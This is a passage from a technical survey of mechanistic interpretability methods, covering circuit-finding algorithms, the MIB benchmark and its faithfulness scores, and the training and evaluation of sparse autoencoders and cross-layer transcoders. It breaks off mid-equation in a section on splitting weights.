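CircuitLasso was faster than SHIFT on a task that involved predicting people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. It found the relevant features in Gemma 2 9B in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and accuracy was similar after retraining the classifier. The features came from a single layer, so this is evidence that CircuitLasso can choose features quickly, but not that it can recover a circuit.

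### Recovering known features

SAEs and transcoders usually have no reference to be compared with, because nobody knows which features an ordinary model uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) provided one by training a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token and sets the rest to zero. The block's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure an SAE is supposed to find.

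This doesn't guarantee that the neurons stand for recognisable concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 of them. A language model described each neuron, then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

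They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the middle blocks, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature whose direction was most similar and averaged the similarities:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the vector that neuron i adds to the output, rⱼ is the direction of learned feature j, and N is the number of neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, because each neuron is scored on its best match among them.

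The SAE's low score is surprising because its task seems easier. The SAE receives the output it has to rebuild, and the true vectors would be a valid solution. Its squared reconstruction error was only about 4% of the output's variation, yet most of its features pointed well away from the true ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

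Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can learn directions that are merely convenient for reconstructing the output. A transcoder receives only the block's input, so it also has to learn when each neuron becomes active. The transcoder kept its lead when they changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them. But in all these versions, it has much the same form as the block it approximates, which may help it more here than in an ordinary model.

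The similarity score works like recall. It rewards a close match for each true neuron but doesn't penalise spurious features, and one learned feature can be the best match for several neurons. The testbed also has known neurons but no known circuits. Korznikov and colleagues used ablation, as they would have in any other model, to find an 11-neuron circuit for predicting "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy.

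Ordinary models probably make the task harder, because they have to fit many features into fewer neurons. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block, about 150 of the sparse block's neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of a typical neuron in the ordinary block. One neuron in the ordinary block combined signals about body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

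## Shared benchmarks and the limits of faithfulness scores

Researchers who propose a faster circuit search usually also choose the task, prompts, ablation and score for testing it. A faithfulness of 0.9 can therefore mean different things in different papers. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to fix these choices in advance, so that every method is tested the same way.

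### Tasks, models and hidden prompts

For circuits, MIB has four tasks. Two of them, the Mary-and-John task (IOI) and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, are familiar from earlier research. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because researchers had hardly studied them. One consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The other uses ARC, an existing set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. The models are GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. There is little point in looking for the circuit behind a task that a model can't do, so the benchmark covers only 11 combinations of model and task, counting the two parts of ARC separately. GPT-2 small, for example, appears only in IOI.

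Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual. For IOI it uses a third name, for arithmetic it uses two other numbers, and for multiple-choice questions it reorders or relabels the options. If each team chose its own counterfactuals, the teams would be finding circuits for different tasks.

Developers can tune their methods on public prompts but never see the private test set. They upload circuits of nine sizes, or a score for every edge, and the organisers' system runs the test. For IOI, the private prompts use new sentence templates as well as new names and objects. Some of the datasets are small. The colour questions have only 110 training prompts and 50 prompts in each test set, so each test prompt makes up 2% of the result.

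### From one circuit to a score for the method

MIB normalises the faithfulness of a circuit C in much the same way as Hanna and colleagues:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. The score m is a logit difference, usually between the right answer and the one that the counterfactual prompt calls for. Suppose it is 4 in the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 3 in the circuit. The circuit then recovers four of the five points between the two extremes, so f = 4/5 = 0.8.

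Most methods rank edges and can produce a circuit of any size, so a comparison at one size could favour whichever method happens to do well there. The benchmark therefore tests circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, adds the full model, and plots f against the share of edges k. Two areas summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so 0 is the best possible score.

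CPR and CMD conflict when a circuit overshoots, meaning its f is above 1. If the circuit in the example had a logit difference of 6.5, f would be 7.5/5 = 1.5. This would raise CPR above the score of a perfect copy of the model, but add as much to CMD as a circuit with f = 0.5. Circuits often overshoot by leaving out components that work against the right answer. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, one version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20. The full model accounts for 0.25 of that, so the circuits' average f must be nearly 4. Such circuits may help explain what makes the model good at the task, but they are poor descriptions of what it does.

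Mueller and colleagues also build different circuits for the two measures. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD they keep those with the highest absolute scores, which include edges that count strongly against the right answer. Because each measure tests a different set of circuits, a method can do well on both.

Large circuits dominate both areas because the horizontal axis shows the share of edges on a linear rather than logarithmic scale. Under the benchmark's formula, the full model and the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together get 85% of the weight, while all circuits with 1% or less get 1.4%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything at 5% would have a CMD of 0.03, which looks nearly perfect. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, whereas ACDC's circuit for IOI in Khadka's tests had 211. A good CMD is therefore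 weak evidence about circuits small enough to study by hand.

Under this formula, a useless method, for which f is 0 at every size except the full model, has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits score close to these values in practice.

### When the fast method's circuit scores higher

Exact edge patching measures the effects that attribution methods estimate, so one would expect its circuits to be at least as good. The table gives results on the public test set for the three combinations where Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching. They left out any method that took more than a week. The table includes both versions of EAP-IG, one that blends inputs and one that blends activations. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) trains a mask over all edges.

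| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CMD | IOI, GPT-2: CPR | IOI, Qwen: CMD | IOI, Qwen: CPR | Colours, Qwen: CMD | Colours, Qwen: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
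| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Exact patching is best on both measures in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen its CMD is far worse than that of either version of EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this could be because they used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow. They also note a more basic limitation of exact patching, which is that it measures each edge with all the others intact even though the test removes many at once.

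A less exact method can gain from this when heads are redundant. Suppose heads A and B each supply the right name, and the score is a + b − ab, where a and b are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching either head alone leaves the score at 1, so exact patching gives both an effect of 0 and a small circuit may omit both. EAP-IG's input version moves the two heads towards their counterfactual values together. Along that path, the score's slope with respect to each head rises from 0 to 1, so each gets an effect of −1/2 and both stay in the circuit. These effects are wrong as estimates of single-head patching but more useful for choosing a circuit.

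Redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Plain EAP would also give both heads an effect of 0, yet its CMD in Qwen is much better than exact patching's. UGS, which considers many edges together, isn't the best method overall. The smaller sample used for exact patching may therefore matter more than the redundancy, and running exact patching on as many examples as EAP would show whether it does.

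EAP also gets a respectable CMD of 0.15 for IOI in Qwen, but its CPR of 0.26 is no better than random. Both metrics use the same edge scores, so the poor CPR must come from keeping only the edges with the highest positive scores. This suggests that the sign of an estimate can be less reliable than its size.

Methods that score whole components or neurons do badly on CMD. Node attribution patching has a CMD of 0.38 for IOI in GPT-2 small, more than ten times EAP's. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so these methods use up the edge allowance quickly, and a poor CMD is weak evidence of whether they find the right components. They sometimes do well on CPR. For the colour questions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, node attribution patching with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of the methods Mueller and colleagues tested, at 1.71 and 1.87.

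### A check against known edges

MIB includes one model whose true circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained this small transformer, which has six layers with four heads each, to perform IOI through a chosen circuit, in the style of InterpBench. The AUC for ranking the circuit's edges above the others was 0.81 for EAP-IG with activations, 0.74 for UGS, 0.73 for EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG with inputs.

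Exact patching had an AUC of 0.28, which means it tended to rank true edges below the others. Noisy scores would give about 0.5, so neither a small sample nor missed redundancy easily explains a result this far below chance. Many of the true edges may have had large negative effects, which would put them near the bottom if the ranking took sign into account. If so, the fault would lie in how the scores were ranked, not in the measurements.

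This column also ranks the methods differently from CMD. Information flow routes, which uses no interventions, has the same AUC as EAP-IG with inputs, but its CMD for IOI ranges from 0.42 to 0.83 across the four language models and is worse than random in two of them. EAP's CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages, but averages did slightly better on the known circuit (0.78 against 0.73). The known-circuit test scores edges without ablation, so part of the counterfactual version's advantage elsewhere probably comes from matching the benchmark's ablation. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only one small model.

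Results on the private test set mostly match the public ones. The CMD scores for IOI differ by only a few hundredths for nearly all methods, despite the new templates and names. The clearest exception is CPR on the hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where EAP-IG with inputs fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. The private questions come from the same dataset, so a real drop of that size would be surprising, and one of the runs may contain an error.

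### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, most of which improved existing methods instead of replacing them.

Mondorf and colleagues combined methods in three ways. They averaged each edge's scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, which worked better than taking the highest or lowest of the three. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, much as Gu and colleagues did with EAP. Finally, they averaged all four sets of scores.

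Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how the search selects edges from them:

1. Draw many random samples from the training prompts, with replacement, and average each edge's scores within each sample.
2. Discard edges whose average is positive in some samples and negative in others.
3. Fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive edges, and the rest with those of the highest absolute score.
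4. Choose the edges as a set by integer linear programming, instead of adding them greedily one at a time.

The resampling in the first two steps is called bootstrapping. Suppose one edge scores 0.2 on all five prompts and another scores 3, 3, −2, −2 and −1. Both average 0.2, but the second edge's average would be negative in many resamples, so the method would drop it. Resampling requires no further model runs if the program has saved the scores for each prompt.

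Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. They changed only the messages passing along one path, so that other paths sharing some of its edges stayed the same.

Arad and colleagues report scores for the older methods that match Mueller and colleagues' results on the public test set, but the new entries were scored on the private test set. The table gives private-set scores for both the older methods and the new entries on IOI in the two smallest models.

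| Method | GPT-2: CMD | GPT-2: CPR | Qwen: CMD | Qwen: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.01 | 2.39 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.73 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.02 | 1.84 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| Average of three estimates | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.03 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 1.71 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
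| Bootstrapped selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Averaging clearly raised CPR, and the average of all four methods narrowly beat exact patching in GPT-2 small. CMD had almost no room to improve. The bootstrapped method covered nine of the 11 combinations and was usually level with EAP-IG or slightly better. It raised CPR for IOI in Llama 3.1 8B from 2.04 to 2.39, but its CMD on the colour questions in that model was 0.45, about three times as bad as EAP-IG's.

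Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method depends on the measure. They also did not compare running times, which matter a great deal for the combined methods because an average takes at least as much computation as all its members. In Bhaskar and colleagues' timings, Edge Pruning took over a hundred times as long as EAP on 200 examples. Averaging only the three gradient estimates avoids the mask training and gave the same CPR in Qwen. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, so newer entries may have overtaken these.

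### Scoring features by the variable they carry

MIB has a second track for methods for locating a particular variable inside a model. One hypothesis is that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for "17+25" and 0 for "30+47". If certain features hold the carry, copying their values from the second prompt into a run on the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

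Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to fit the hypothesis, usually did best. It averaged 95% across the layers of Gemma 2 2B for the answer token in the colour questions. Selecting single dimensions of the activation vector with a trained mask gave 84%, and selecting SAE features the same way gave 73%. The SAEs take far more computation to train but did not improve the score on this test.

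A team in the shared task added nonlinear functions to the training of these directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average accuracy for a city's continent from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough mapping might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Either could produce a high score, so more controls would be needed to tell the two apart.

### What the ablation adds to the score

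A benchmark can test every method with the same ablation, but the methods might rank differently under another one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Heads and MLP blocks; separate queries, keys and values; neurons; features |
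| What to ablate | Whole components; edges; complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Another prompt's activation; an average; zero; random noise |
| Tokens | All; only certain positions |
| Direction | Counterfactual values into the original run; original values into the counterfactual run |
| Target | The circuit; everything outside it |

Among seven well-known papers, no two made all six choices in the same way. Seemingly minor changes to these choices had large effects on the faithfulness scores of published circuits.

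The choice between components and edges shows why. Suppose a circuit consists of the chain I→A→B→O, from the input through heads A and B to the output. A test that ablates whole components outside the circuit removes neither head, so it leaves the direct edge from A to O intact even though the circuit excludes that edge. If the model relies on that edge, the circuit passes the test on components but fails the test on edges. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the original IOI circuit in terms of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads.

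The direction matters for a similar reason. Replacing everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values forces the original prompt's information to go through the circuit. Putting A's and B's original values into a counterfactual run does not, because A's output can still reach O directly. Both procedures test whether the circuit is enough to produce the answer, and researchers have called both results faithfulness.

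Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Researchers who report a faithfulness of 0.9 therefore need to state which ablation they used, just as they need to state the circuit's size.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They call a pair misranked if

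Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where B is the better circuit and W the worse one. F is the negative KL divergence from the intact model, so higher is better. Q measures how often the circuit's answer matches the model's, including the model's mistakes. For greater-than, any later year counts as correct.

They used 100 prompts for each search, a separate 100 to measure F, and another 100 to measure Q. For Q, they always replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts (resampling), averaging over three such prompts each time. For F, they also tried replacing the activations with averages or zeros.

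They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the edges) 30 times each on IOI, greater-than, Python documentation and acronyms, then compared circuits that the same method found for the same task. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average gap in Q between the circuits in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Method | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
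|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

A coin toss would misrank about half the pairs, or fewer if some are tied. Resampling also misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs in each task when Geng and colleagues made circuits by randomly swapping components of published ones, without using a search algorithm.

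They attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation replaces that input with values that may not suit the prompt. A circuit could then score well because it handles the replacement values well, rather than because it works the way the model does.

To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points, half of them from InterpBench models. They left the circuits alone but gave some components their original input back:

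1. Group the ablated edges by the component that receives them.
2. Restore the intact model's values in a random 80% of the groups, and check whether F now prefers the better circuit.
3. Try up to ten random choices at this level, then do the same with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, drawing from a set that worked before if there is one.
4. Test every successful choice again on the prompts reserved for Q.

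This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the input to a single component.

The result shows that the ranking depends on the values outside the circuit, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. Each pair has only two possible orders, and the search had up to 50 attempts to find the other one. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing any ranking, right or wrong, more than 99% of the searches would succeed. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule this out, since a change that reverses the order on one sample will usually reverse it on another. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it reverses those, but the paper's main text doesn't describe this control.

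### How much of the misranking is real

One objection is that Q is not a neutral standard, because it also comes from ablated runs and suffers from the same distortion. When F also uses resampling, the two measures differ only in their prompts and in what they compare, and KL divergence and answer agreement can reasonably give different results. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first has the wrong answer but a divergence of only 0.007, while the second has the right answer and a divergence of 0.69. Q scores the second circuit higher, but the first is arguably the better copy because the model gave the two names nearly even probabilities.

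Most of the gaps are also tiny. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, one answer accounts for a third of a point in most tasks. The median gap among misranked pairs under resampling was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. Of the 5,316 pairs compared, 959 were misranked, and only 36 of those differed by five points or more. The misranking rates of 13% to 24% therefore mostly reflect circuits that are about equally good. Q is also a doubtful standard on the documentation task, where even the published circuit matches the model's answers only 34% of the time.

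Part of the finding still holds, and it extends beyond KL divergence. Under resampling, scores based on logit differences misranked 16% of the pairs, and scores based on probability differences misranked 18%. A small lead in faithfulness is therefore a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size. This also applies to the top of MIB's leaderboard, where several methods are within 0.01 of each other on CMD.

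The results for zero ablation are harder to dismiss. In the ten InterpBench models, the built-in circuits match the model's answers at least 97% of the time and are known to be correct without relying on Q. Geng and colleagues compared them with 1,769 altered versions of the same size. With zero ablation, F scored the altered version higher than the built-in circuit in 364 cases where the altered version matched the model's answers at least five percentage points less often. This happened once with averages and never with resampling. Resampling may have an advantage here because InterpBench's training also swaps activations between inputs, so these circuits, unlike those in ordinary language models, were trained to work with values from other prompts.

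## Substituting learned features for parts of the model

The circuit tests described so far remove parts of the original model and keep the rest. An analysis built on an SAE or a transcoder instead inserts a new network into the model, which has to be trained first. This training takes much of the compute, so many of the shortcuts aim to reduce it. The natural test of the substitute is to run the model with it in place and compare the predictions with the original model's.

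### Training objectives

A transcoder's loss has the same form as an SAE's, a squared error plus a price λ for each active feature, but the target is the MLP block's output y. With a for the feature activations and W for the decoder's weights, a transcoder minimises

‖y − Wa‖² + λ‖a‖₀

A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all layers at once and lets a feature at layer i contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its prediction for layer j is

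ŷⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ aᵢ, summed over all i ≤ j

and the loss adds up the squared errors of all layers. As Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, explain, similar features often appear in several layers, and a CLT can represent them with one feature, which makes the graphs of a computation smaller.

JumpReLU and TopK are two common ways to keep most features at zero. JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a learned threshold, and a penalty in the loss reduces the number of active features. TopK keeps the k largest activations and zeroes the others, so researchers know the number of active features in advance and don't need the penalty.

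### What the training costs

For a model with L layers, per-layer transcoders need L decoders, while a CLT needs L(L + 1)/2 because its features at each layer write to that layer and all later ones. The table shows the resulting number of weights for two trained CLTs and for per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

| Model | Layers | Features per layer | Weights, per-layer transcoders | Weights, CLT |
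|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 20.4 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32,768 | 9.7 billion | 94.2 billion |

Both CLTs are more than ten times as large as the models they describe. Draye and colleagues trained the one for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens of web text, which took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs (136 GPU-hours). Its weights take up about 41 GB at 16 bits each, and the optimiser stores several more numbers per weight, so their open-source library, CLT-Forge, divides the features among the GPUs.

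Training also requires the input and output of every MLP block for every token. The program can compute these during training, or compute them once and store them, which is faster if it uses them several times. For the Llama run, storing them would have taken about 20 TB. Draye and colleagues reduced this to around 4 TB by rounding the values to 8 bits and compressing the files. The rounding introduces an error of 12.5%, so the CLT trains on slightly altered activations.

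In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the CLT for Qwen3-8B on 3.2 billion tokens, by which point the error had stopped falling. They measure the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the true output. Always predicting the average output gives an FVU of 100%, and a perfect copy gives 0%. Their CLT reached 27%.

Wider dictionaries reduce this error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the FVU is proportional to m^−0.16, where m is the number of features per layer, so doubling the width lowers it by about 11%. If this relationship held far beyond the widths they tested, halving the error would take a CLT about 76 times as wide, with about seven trillion weights.

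Sparse decoding saves computation without changing the result. An ordinary decoder multiplies every feature by its weights, even though nearly all of them are zero, while a sparse decoder looks up only the weights of the active features. For dictionaries as wide as the Llama CLT's, Draye and colleagues found that sparse decoding is faster once fewer than about 100 features are active, a level reached a third of the way through training.

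Zhuo and colleagues timed one step of 8,192 tokens on 128 GPUs at 1.025 seconds with an ordinary decoder and 0.355 seconds with a sparse one. Part of the gain came from dividing the decoder's weights differently among the GPUs, which alone reduced the time to 0.552 seconds. At these speeds, 3.2 billion tokens would take about 111 hours with the ordinary decoder and 39 with the sparse one.

### Cheaper dictionaries and what they change

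Other ways to reduce computation produce a different dictionary than full training would. *Group-SAE* (2024) trains one SAE for each group of similar layers instead of one per layer. This reduced training computation in three models, by more than half in the best case. The FVU rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and the percentage change in the model's loss worsened by about 0.6 points. Most features were strongest at one layer but also active in neighbouring ones, so researchers can't tell which layer uses a feature just from its presence in the shared dictionary.

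*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduces the Switch SAE, which splits the dictionary into smaller ones called experts. A small routing network picks one expert for each activation, and only that expert runs. With 16 experts of 2,048 features each, the dictionary has 32,768 features, but each activation passes through only a sixteenth of the encoder. This allows faster training with the same number of features, or more features for the same computation.

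Two experts may learn the same feature because neither has access to the other's features. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) reports that this is common in Switch SAEs and attributes their frequent failure to outperform an ordinary TopK SAE to it. The paper's version activates at least two experts at a time and picks the strongest features from all of them together, so it saves less compute. Duplicates can also mislead later experiments, since one copy can stand in for another, as backup heads do.

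Zhuo and colleagues' method shares one budget of active features across all 36 layers. For each token, it ranks the features of every layer together, by their activation multiplied by the length of everything they would write, and keeps the top 360. With a fixed ten features per layer, more than 40% of the variance was unexplained in layers 15 to 19, but less than 4% in the last layer. The shared budget gives layer 16 about 14 features per token and the last layer fewer than one.

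This lowered the average FVU only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers but got worse in the nine closest to the output, so a lower average doesn't guarantee better predictions. The advantage over JumpReLU looks larger. A JumpReLU CLT with a target of 360 active features stalled at 452 and still had an FVU of 32.17%, and 41% of its features had stopped firing. More tuning might have helped, but each attempt would have required another training run. Zhuo and colleagues evaluated the CLTs by reconstruction and by scores computed within attribution graphs, neither of which compares the model's next-token predictions with and without the CLT.

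Another group of methods trains on those predictions directly. An end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the distribution with the SAE inserted. This requires running all later layers forwards and backwards at every training step. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, avoid most of this computation by training only the last layer's features on the output distribution. They then work backwards, training each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. Their method takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training and well under half as long as end-to-end training, which therefore takes more than three times as long as ordinary training.

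*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) keeps ordinary training and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical budget. The loss in this final phase is

MSE + α·KL, with α = MSE/KL

where MSE is the mean squared error. If the squared error is 0.30 and the divergence 0.06, α is 5 and the two terms count equally. The squared error matters because many different activations can lead to the same output, and training on KL divergence alone lets the reconstruction drift towards any of them. The short final phase slightly outperformed full end-to-end training. However, as with Edge Pruning, the KL divergence is then both the objective and the test.

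One can also keep the SAE fixed and adapt the model to it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains small corrections to the model's weights with the SAE in place. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the original model. But the SAE's features then describe the adapted model, and the original may behave differently wherever the corrections matter. The lower loss is therefore not evidence that the SAE describes the original any better.

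### Testing the substitute by its predictions

Besides the KL divergence from the original model, researchers also measure cross-entropy loss and how often the original and modified models rank the same token first. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. Comparing the top-ranked tokens is the simplest check.

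These measures can give different results. Suppose the next word is "Mary", and the original model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5, "John" 0.4 and "Sally" 0.1. Now suppose a substitute swaps the probabilities of "John" and "Sally". The top answer and the loss stay the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence is the most informative of the three if the aim is to copy the model rather than predict the text well.

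A raw increase in loss is hard to judge, so many papers rescale it so that the original model scores 100% and a model with the activation set to zero scores 0%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows that this scale can overstate fidelity. An SAE with 16 million features, inserted into GPT-4, scored 98.2%, but the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well. For example, if the loss is 2 in the original model and 12 with the activation zeroed, an SAE that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%.

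The second comparison, sometimes called pretraining compute recovered, is much stricter because loss falls very slowly late in training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) to a 67-million-parameter model with a loss of 2.71. A substitute with a loss of 2.72 recovered only 82% of the training computation, and one with a loss of 2.94 recovered 12%.

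Reconstruction error is still useful for comparing dictionaries of the same kind. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also reports that for TopK SAEs with a fixed number of active features, squared error predicts the KL divergence and the increase in loss very well as the dictionary gets wider. This relationship may not hold across different kinds of substitute, because some errors in an activation affect the output far more than others of the same size.

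### From one layer to the whole model

When only one layer has a substitute, the substitute receives correct input from the layers before it, and the original layers after it can compensate for some of its errors. When every layer has a substitute, each one after the first receives input that the earlier ones have distorted.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs for CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. The CLTs explained 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over the model's 12 layers. To test them, the team replaced a consecutive range of MLP blocks and let the errors build up. Replacement worked best in the later layers, or across all layers if it affected only the token that summarises the image. Classification accuracy sometimes improved, though changed answers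 may not show up in accuracy, as happened with the CodeLlama circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how error builds up across layers in their small language model, which has four layers. They trained a transcoder for each layer to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output with only that layer replaced. Replacing one MLP block at a time raised the loss by an average of 0.13 to 0.19, depending on how many features were active. Replacing all four at once raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, somewhat more than the sum of the separate increases, which was 0.52 to 0.76. Large models have many more layers, so their total error would be large even if the separate increases simply added up.

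### Three ways to insert the same substitute

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols for testing a set of transcoders:

1. Single-layer: replace one MLP block and leave the others alone.
2. Clean-input: replace all the blocks, but give each transcoder the input that its block would have received in the original model.
3. Error-propagating: replace all the blocks, and give each transcoder the input produced by the substitutes before it.

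The three protocols would give the same result if every transcoder reproduced its block exactly, but they can differ greatly if the transcoders have learned to correct one another's errors. Suppose the first always writes 0.1 too much and the second always writes 0.1 too little. Together they give the right output, but inserting either one alone leaves its error uncorrected. A transcoder can also learn to detect an earlier error in its input and remove it, so it behaves differently on input without that error.

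To see how much this happens, they trained two sets of per-layer transcoders on the KL divergence of the output, one with clean inputs and the other with propagating errors. The table gives the increase in loss when they replaced all four MLP blocks. The last row is for their own method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which splits the model's weights into small parts instead of training new networks to imitate its blocks.

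| Substitute | Clean-input test | Error-propagating test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with propagating errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

An increase of 0.18 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of 1.2, while an increase of 2.9 means it falls by a factor of 18. The same transcoders can therefore look excellent or useless depending on how they are inserted, even though both tests use the original model's outputs as the standard. CLTs showed the same pattern.

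The experiment also corrected an earlier comparison in the same paper, in which VPD had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, using three ways of counting them. VPD trains on the model's output, but the transcoders in that comparison had trained in the usual way, on each layer's activations. Once the transcoders also trained on the output, VPD lost its advantage in tests that matched the transcoders' training. With 16 active features, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23 in the clean-input test, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD was still more stable when the protocol changed.

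Training on the output also makes the learned features less consistent between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each kind of transcoder twice from different random starting points and matched each feature with the most similar one from the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on activations, but 0.44 for those trained on the output. VPD's parts scored about 0.5. Many different sets of features can evidently produce similar outputs, so a low KL divergence doesn't show which set the model uses, if any.

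### Splitting the weights

Each weight matrix W in VPD becomes a sum of simple matrices,

W = Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ + Δ

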